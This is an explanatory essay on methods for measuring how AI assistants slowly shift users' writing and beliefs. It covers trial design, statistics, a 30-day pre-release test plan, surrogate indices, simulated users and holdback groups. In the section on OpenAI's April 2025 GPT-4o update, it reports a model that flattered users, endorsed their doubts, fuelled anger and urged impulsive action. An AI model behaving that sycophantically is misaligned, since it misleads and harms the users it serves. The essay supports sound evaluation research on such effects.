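Text detectors are not enough to catch AI-written survey answers. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that existing detectors often recognised answers written entirely by AI but did little better than guessing when an AI agent imitated a particular person. Looking for patterns across all of someone's answers, such as suspiciously even lengths, worked better but still caught only 28% of the imitations at a 5% false alarm rate.

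Supervision works better but isn't perfect. Contractor and Reyes had two supervisors in each room. Everyone was supposed to take the test straight after the first session's essay unaided, but students who had just had access to AI were 9.6 percentage points more likely to admit breaking the rules. Leaving out those who admitted it cut the estimated learning gain from 0.28 standard deviations to 0.15. A week later, neither the supervisors nor the students reported any rule-breaking. A large online study could have a random tenth of its participants write under supervision, in person or on a video call, and check whether the drift appears among them too.

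In a panel, the same few people may get help every time. The top 5% of people in Sehgal and colleagues' sample accounted for 64% of the assisted work, so researchers should check each person's paste record across all dates. Removing people counts as attrition, so if the checks remove more people from the assistant group, researchers should report the result with and without the removed people and calculate Lee's bounds.

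### Repeated questions, practice and novelty

Comparing against a control group removes only the changes that would have happened equally in both groups, so different side effects of taking part require different comparisons.

| Problem | How it shows | Comparison that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| People get better at the tasks | Scores improve in every group | A control group that does the same tasks on the same dates |
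| People with an assistant write more | Their unaided writing becomes longer or more fluent | A control group that writes alone for the same amount of time |
| Frequent questions change behaviour | Only people who answer often change | Random subgroups, with and without the assistant, measured only at the start and end |
| A new assistant is exciting | The effect is large at first and then shrinks | A random group that starts later, compared with long-term users on the same day |

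A rating that novelty should not affect also helps researchers distinguish fading novelty from survey fatigue. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm models' lead in engagingness shrank over the month, but helpfulness ratings stayed about the same. If participants had just grown tired of answering, both ratings would probably have fallen.

### Comparing trends and counting outcomes

A common mistake is to find a significant trend in one group and none in another, then conclude that the trends differ. Cheng and colleagues' paper has a good example of why this is wrong. They analysed 95,405 messages from Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial of flattering, neutral and challenging assistants, and measured how often people asked the AI to judge or decide a personal matter.

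| Assistant | Correlation with session number | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Neutral | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Challenging | 0.55 | 0.06 |

Cheng and colleagues also tested directly whether the trends differed, and found no sign that they did (p = 0.990). Such requests rose at a similar pace in all three groups, so the result above doesn't show that dependence grows with flattery but not with neutrality. The overall level did differ, at 5.4% of messages with the flattering assistant, 5.5% with the challenging one and 4.4% with the neutral one.

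The arithmetic is simple. Suppose one group's score rises by 0.10 a week and another's by 0.06, each with a standard error of 0.045. The p-values are 0.03 and 0.18. The difference is 0.04, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{0.045^2 + 0.045^2} = 0.064$$

The p-value for the difference is therefore about 0.53. Readers can do this calculation whenever a paper reports a slope and standard error for each group, as long as the groups contain different people.

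Measuring many outcomes causes another kind of false finding, because some will be significant by chance. Akbulut and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which aims to keep the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%. Researchers rank the p-values from smallest to largest and give each a limit, which is 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests. With five tests, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30, the first three count as significant. The fourth is below 0.05 but above its limit of 0.04, so it does not count.

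A correction for multiple comparisons works only if readers know how many outcomes the researchers examined. Researchers can show this by preregistering the study, which means publishing their plan before they see the data. For a study of drift, the plan should specify the main outcome for style and for belief, the measurement date that counts, the groups to compare, the rule for excluding people and how to handle missing answers.

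After the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in 2024, Costello and colleagues had some participants talk to a chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories about it. Two months later, in an analysis that was not preregistered, these people were less likely to think the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden (p = 0.004). The researchers preregistered their next follow-up, after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, and asked participants about a later mass shooting. This time the chatbot made almost no difference to beliefs about the new event (d = −0.02, p = 0.75), though general conspiracy beliefs were slightly lower (p = 0.044). The events differed, so the second result doesn't disprove the first, but it makes a lasting effect much less certain.

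### A checklist for judging a finished study

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Did people do the main task without an assistant? | The researchers measured only assisted text |
| Did researchers measure people before exposure began? | The first measurement came after weeks of use |
| Who is the comparison group? | Everyone used an assistant, or people chose their own group |
| How many people left each group, and when? | The paper gives only a total, or the effect's sign changes within Lee's bounds |
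| How much did the control group use AI? | Nobody asked, or the only figure comes from before the study |
| Could participants influence one another? | Colleagues or classmates were in different groups |
| Which model version did people use on each date? | The paper names only a brand, such as "ChatGPT" |
| How did researchers keep the unaided task unaided? | They relied on an instruction or a text detector |
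| Do a few extreme scores produce the result? | The averages differ but the medians do not |
| Did researchers compare the groups' changes directly? | One trend is significant, another is not, and there is no test of the difference |
| Does a claim about homogenization rest on spread? | The paper reports only averages, or counts pairs of texts as separate people |
| Does the main result match the preregistered plan? | The main outcome is new, or planned outcomes are missing |
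| What does the confidence interval rule out? | "No effect" rests on an interval that includes effects large enough to matter |
| How long did the study last? | A claim about years rests on days or weeks |

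## What can be detected before a model is released

Slow drift may take a year to show, but an evaluator usually has only weeks to judge a new model. In the United States, 30 days is the obvious period to plan for. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework for early government access to powerful models. Developers could give that access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to "other trusted partners". The public may get the model later still, so testers could have more than 30 days, but the order doesn't guarantee them any testing time.

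The order also doesn't address users' beliefs or writing. The only tests it asks for measure what a model can do in cybersecurity, and its confidentiality rules would be hard to keep if thousands of members of the public were chatting with the model. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished, so it was unclear which models it covers.

A trial with users before release would need the developer's agreement, and few developers would delay a release for much longer than a month. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to one model, GPT-4o, in about a year, so a six-month study could easily end after the version it tested had been replaced.

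### A 30-day schedule

The following plan assumes that researchers already have ethics approval, a preregistered analysis and a pool of people who have agreed to take part.

| Days | Participants | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | About 100 people try the whole procedure | Researchers collect its answers to writing prompts and opinion questions |
| 3–4 | Everyone does the unaided tasks, then joins one of three groups at random | Researchers score the answers for political lean, favoured words and sameness |
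| 5–25 | Two groups have a session every weekday for three weeks; everyone repeats the unaided tasks halfway | Researchers resend the same prompts weekly to check that the model hasn't changed |
| 26–27 | Everyone does the unaided tasks, then has one session with the new model | |
| 28–30 | | Researchers run the planned analysis and write the report |

One group uses the new model, one uses the model it will replace, and one has no assigned assistant. People in the last group first use the new model in the final session, so that they can be compared with those who have used it for three weeks. Without a pool of volunteers, recruitment would take most of the first week and leave only two weeks for using the models.

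The two-day pilot is worth running. Akbulut and colleagues ran a pilot with 119 people and noticed that their chatbot sometimes heightened the emotion in a conversation, so they rewrote its instructions. Evaluators of a finished model can't do this, because they would no longer be testing the version due for release, but they can report the problem in the first week.

To have 1,000 people finish in each of three groups, the researchers would need about 4,150 people to complete the first survey. This estimate is based on Akbulut and colleagues' study, in which 1,381 people completed the first survey, 1,107 started the sessions and 999 finished all five. More people may drop out over three weeks than over five days, although Kirk and colleagues kept 91% of those who started for a full month. Their two main studies had 3,534 participants, so a trial of this size is feasible. But their fieldwork,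 which included a smaller study to calibrate the model, ran from 4 April to 25 June, and a 30-day trial would leave no time to repeat any of the work.

### What 30 days can and cannot show

If people's first and last scores correlate at 0.6, a trial with 1,000 people finishing in each group can detect a difference as small as 0.10 standard deviations between the groups' averages. It can also detect homogenization if variance falls by at least about 16%.

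| Finding | Before release? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The model leans to one side, or gives everyone similar text | Within reach | It takes days and needs no participants |
| One session shifts opinions or wording | Within reach | A few hundred people per group can show a shift of 0.2 |
| Three weeks of use shift an average by 0.10 or more | Within reach | The trial is large enough |
| An effect is growing | Partly within reach | Only fast growth stands out from the noise |
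| A small effect builds up over a year | Out of reach | At 0.01 a week, it is only 0.03 after three weeks |
| A population's writing or views converge | Out of reach | Any fall in variance is probably well under 16% by then |
| Users change other people, or the next model | Out of reach | The participants are strangers and the model is fixed |

The first row describes the model rather than its users, but it is still valuable because a model that gives everyone the same plot idea, or argues one side of most policy questions, could cause drift in an obvious way. Evaluators should run the same prompts on the model being replaced, since a lean that both models share will not appear as a difference between their users.

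Early growth in an effect is hard to detect. Suppose the new model's effect is 0.10 halfway through the trial and 0.15 at the end. With 1,000 people per group and a correlation of 0.6 between the two measurements, the growth of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.04 and would be statistically significant in only about a quarter of such trials. The effect would need to grow by about 0.11 for a trial to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the growth. Seeing no growth over three weeks is therefore weak evidence that an effect has stopped growing.

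A mathematical model by Qiu and colleagues helps to explain why a trial cannot capture effects that pass between people. In it, many users and one AI estimate the same unknown quantity. The AI learns from the users, who treat its answers as independent evidence, although those answers partly repeat their own views. They therefore count their own beliefs twice. The group settles on a false answer if

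$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

where $N-1$ is the number of users, $\lambda_1$ is how much weight the AI gives each user's belief, and $\lambda_2$ is how much weight each user gives the AI's. With 100 users, both weights need only exceed 0.1.

In a trial before release, the AI doesn't learn from the participants, so $\lambda_1$ and the product are both zero, however many people take part. The trial therefore removes the loop that might cause the harm. The formula doesn't prove that such a loop exists in real life, where people check facts and models also learn from sources other than their users. But if it does exist, only observation across several releases could reveal it.

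### Predicting a slow effect from fast ones

One shortcut is a surrogate outcome, as when doctors use the size of a tumour to predict survival. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into one prediction. For an assistant, their method would work like this:

1. Find an older study that measured people at week 3 and again at month 12. It need not involve the new model.
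2. Use it to work out how the week-3 measures predict the month-12 outcome.
3. Apply that prediction to everyone in the new three-week trial, and compare the groups' average predictions.

If the prediction is a weighted sum, the estimated long-term effect is

$$\hat\tau_{\text{month 12}} = \sum_k \beta_k\,\tau_k$$

where $\tau_k$ is the new model's effect on early measure $k$, and $\beta_k$ is the weight of that measure in the older study. Suppose that by week 3 the new model has added 0.5 AI-favoured words per 1,000 to unaided writing, and two hours to weekly use. In the older study, each extra word at week 3 went with 0.8 extra words at month 12, and each extra hour with 0.1. The predicted effect is 0.5 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.6 words per 1,000.

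Besides random assignment, the method requires two assumptions. Surrogacy means that the new model affects the month-12 outcome only through the early measures. Given someone's week-3 scores and background, knowing which model they used must not improve the prediction. Comparability means that the early measures predict the late outcome equally well in the older study and among the new participants. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes both as requirements that the relationship between the early measures and the late outcome stay the same, with or without the treatment (surrogacy) and in short or long experiments (comparability). A three-week trial can't test surrogacy because it collects no month-12 data.

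The method has worked well in some cases. Athey and colleagues hid the long-term results of a job training experiment in Riverside, California, then predicted them from six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments. The predictions came close to the actual effects over nine years, and the employment estimate had a 35% smaller standard error than the direct estimate. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) found that in about 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, two weeks of data would have led to the same launch decision as two months.

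*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most also thought it rare for an effect to change sign over time, and many found that the early value of an outcome was hard to beat as a predictor of its later value. But early and later results agree more easily on whether to launch a change than on the size of its effect. On the music service Pandora, the effect of extra advertising after a year could be more than double its effect after two months.

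A more basic problem for assistants is that a new model keeps affecting its users every day, so their week-3 scores can't reflect its effects between months 4 and 12. Sigerson and colleagues point out that a permanent change to a service breaks the surrogacy assumption for this reason. By contrast, a job training course ends, and its later effects can plausibly come from the jobs people found soon afterwards.

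Early appeal was a poor guide to later appeal in the month-long trial of warm and cold models. The warm models' lead in engagingness was almost three times as large in the first session as at the end. Researchers could scale down the next model's early lead to correct for this, but the correction would work only if that model's appeal faded in the same way. Kirk and colleagues say this also matters for training, because developers often train models on preferences that people express after a single interaction.

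Sigerson and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment in which the effect reversed over time. The company gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of the rules that push down clickbait and other poor content. After a month, these users were more active, seeing about 0.4% more items. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. The experts expect such reversals in only a few areas, including changes to content quality. Flattery from an assistant could have a similar effect, pleasing users at first but becoming tiresome or harmful later.

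The weights $\beta_k$ cannot yet be estimated for drift in writing and belief, because no trial appears to have measured unaided writing or political opinion at both three weeks and a year. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of surrogates that have predicted long-term results in several studies. Until such a library covers assistants, finding no early effect is a poor reason to clear a model, though an early effect does justify investigating it further.

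### Simulated users

Another shortcut is to replace people with language models that simulate them. A thousand simulated users can have a year's worth of conversations in an afternoon. Several 2026 papers compare simulated users with real people to see whether they change their minds in the same way.

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK to rate their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs before and after reading three Reddit comments on each topic. Six models then simulated each participant, using that person's background, personality and starting opinion. For five of the six models, the average final opinion did not differ significantly from the participants' actual average.

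The predictions for individuals were much worse, off by an average of 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale. GPT-5-Mini predicted the average most accurately of the six models but had the second-largest individual error. The models' answers changed more often than people's but by less, and most models drifted towards neutral answers. When the researchers withheld people's real starting opinions, the simulations failed altogether.

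This makes simulated users especially unsuitable for studying homogenization, because if they tend towards the middle anyway, they will converge whatever the assistant does. Pohl and colleagues add that the error can build up, because each round of a simulation starts from the slightly unrealistic opinions produced by the last. Qiu and colleagues had 100 agents, all run on GPT-4.1-Nano, consult an AI authority that could see the whole group's beliefs. After 200 rounds on one topic, the agents' opinions were extremely concentrated. This illustrates how a feedback loop might work, but it is weak evidence that people would converge as much.

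Models and people are also persuaded by different things. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) examined discussions from a Reddit forum where people say whether a reply changed their view. It found that new content and assertive language swayed people more, while models responded more favorably to replies that stayed close to the topic and had tidy formatting. An assistant that writes neat bullet points could therefore seem more persuasive in tests with simulated users than it is with real people.

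Better simulators may be possible. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their opinion after every message from a persuasive chatbot. About half barely changed their opinion, while the rest changed it early and then drifted partly back. The researchers built a simulated person that updates an explicit network of related beliefs after each message. It scored 81 out of 100 for resembling a human, compared with 80 for real participants and about 65 for an ordinary language model.

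The judge was a language model, so its scores are evidence that the behaviour looked human, but not that it predicted anyone's opinion. The choice of simulator also changed which chatbots appeared most persuasive, which is a concern when comparing two versions of an assistant this way. Simulated users are useful for rehearsing a trial, testing the analysis and finding conversations worth showing to real people. They can't yet replace real participants, and all these comparisons cover belief change over minutes, not months.

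### Evidence from earlier models

A year-long study of last year's model may still apply to this year's. Sigerson and colleagues report that surrogates work only among similar experiments, so one learned from changes to notifications can wrongly predict the effects of changes to ranking. The same reasoning suggests that results about an assistant will transfer to a new model if it resembles the old one in whatever caused the effect, people use it for the same tasks in the same kind of product, and the users are similar.

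The first condition can be tested within days. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models on 100 prompts for how strongly they sought a relationship with the user, to compare their experimental model with real ones. An evaluator could score a new model the same way and use the trial's results to estimate its likely effect on attachment. If the new model scores much higher than its predecessor, the old findings need adjusting, though higher scores did not always mean more attachment in the trial. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale between 2023 and 2025, so a developer shouldn't assume that a new model will score the same as the last.

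Earlier findings are least convincing as evidence about a new model when several things change at once. A new model may come with a memory, a new voice and different instructions, and an earlier study of any one of these would not show how they combine. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and OpenAI later said that together they may have made the model more sycophantic.

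### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

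OpenAI reports that the update's automated evaluations generally looked good, including those of behaviour. In a small randomised test, users seemed to like the new version, judging by their thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and amount of use. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the favourable results, despite the testers' impressions.

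GPT-4o's sycophancy probably came from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One change rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the training signal that had limited flattery. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the programmer Willison quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

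OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to try some models with volunteers first. These changes are sensible, and a simple test of the model's replies might well have caught this fault. Users saw the flattery in individual answers and complained within days, but they would not notice a shift of 0.01 standard deviations a week, so they would not complain about it. None of the promised changes involves measuring the same users repeatedly to see whether they have changed.

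For large launches, OpenAI describes its safety tests in a public document called a system card. Readers looking for evidence about drift in a system card can use the same checklist as for any other study. A score for sycophancy or political bias is useful, but it describes only the model, not its users.

### What has to follow release

A developer that prepares can detect most of the effects after release that it couldn't detect before. The cheapest preparation is to release the model in stages and choose at random who gets it first. The people still waiting are then a control group until they get the model. If the developer starts with volunteers or its most active customers instead, the people waiting are no longer a reliable control group.

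A staged release usually ends within weeks, so the developer also needs a holdback group of randomly chosen users who keep the old version for longer. Detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 4,700 people per group if first and last scores correlate at 0.5. If 5% of those invited agree to do the unaided tasks and half of them are still taking part after a year, the developer must invite about 190,000 people per group. For an assistant with 100 million users, that is about 0.2% of users per group.

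A separate holdback group for each release can still miss drift that accumulates across releases. Suppose four updates in a year each move users' opinions by 0.03. No single comparison would show much, but people kept on the original version all year would differ by 0.12 from users who received all four updates. Sigerson and colleagues warn that such a group shows only the combined effect of the updates, not the effect of each one, so a company would ideally have both kinds of group.

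Holdback groups compare versions of an assistant, so if every version influences users equally, the comparison will show no difference, however large the influence is. A standing panel addresses this by giving the same tasks every month or two to users of many assistants and to people who use none. Its members would already have baseline scores when a new model arrived, so they could also take part in the 30-day trial. After a few years, researchers could use the members' early and late scores to make a first estimate of the missing weights for a surrogate index. Because members chose their own assistants, this estimate would be less trustworthy than one from experiments.

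The developer should set the thresholds for action before seeing any results, because a company with a popular product will find reasons to wait. For political opinion, it could commit to changing the model if the whole confidence interval lies above 0.05, continuing to measure if the interval includes 0.05, and ending the holdback if the whole interval lies below 0.05. Checking every quarter creates four chances a year for a false alarm, but using a 1.25% significance threshold each time keeps the total risk for the year to at most 5%.

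Outside researchers need access to the list of who received which version and when, how much each person used it, and the results of the unaided tasks. Otherwise the public depends on what a company chooses to publish, and the company's promise to monitor a model is of little use. Information about the Facebook experiment, for example, comes partly from an internal company document from 2019.

### Objections

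Cost is the easiest objection to check. Akbulut and colleagues paid $20 an hour for sessions that lasted 26 minutes on average. At those rates, paying the 3,000 finishers in the 30-day trial would cost about $360,000, excluding recruitment fees and computing. A large developer can afford that. Keeping an old model running for a year is more expensive, and experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop cited engineering and maintenance as obstacles. A company could reasonably limit long holdbacks to releases that change a model's personality, memory or political behaviour.

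Privacy is a stronger objection, because the study links people's political opinions to their conversations. An outside organization can hold the participants' answers while the company holds the logs, with only a random code connecting them. The organization can also limit what it publishes to results for groups. Some risk remains, since a person's writing can identify them even without a name.

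Companies often test versions of a product on users without asking, but measuring users' beliefs requires their explicit consent beforehand. Asking afterwards is not enough, because telling people about the bias in the autocomplete experiments did not undo its effect. People who agree to take part may be unusual, so researchers should give both groups the same invitation and describe the result as applying to people like those who accepted.

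The remaining objection is that a holdback group gets a worse model, which is sometimes true. If the new version handles suicidal users better, for example, nobody should have to wait for it. The company can give such fixes to everyone, let people leave the holdback group whenever they like, and set an end date. The comparison is then less clean, because the fixes change the old version and the people who leave may differ from those who stay. For ordinary improvements, the holdback group gives up little, and the company doesn't yet know whether the new model is better for its users over a year.

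### A statement an evaluator could defend

"Testing found no lasting effect on users" is not a claim that any 30-day trial can support. With invented results from the trial described above, an evaluator could defend this one:

> In a randomised trial, 1,000 UK adults used model X for about 20 minutes every weekday for three weeks, and 1,000 others used the model it will replace. On opinion questions answered without an assistant, users of X finished 0.02 standard deviations closer to X's positions than the other group (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). This rules out, at that level of confidence, an average difference of more than 0.09 standard deviations between the two models after three weeks in adults like these. The ratio of the groups' variances was 1.00 (0.88 to 1.13), which rules out a fall in variance of more than 12%. The trial provides no evidence about children, people who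 use the model for hours a day, or the effects of a year's use. A random 0.2% of users will keep the old model for 12 months, and an outside group will publish the comparison every quarter.
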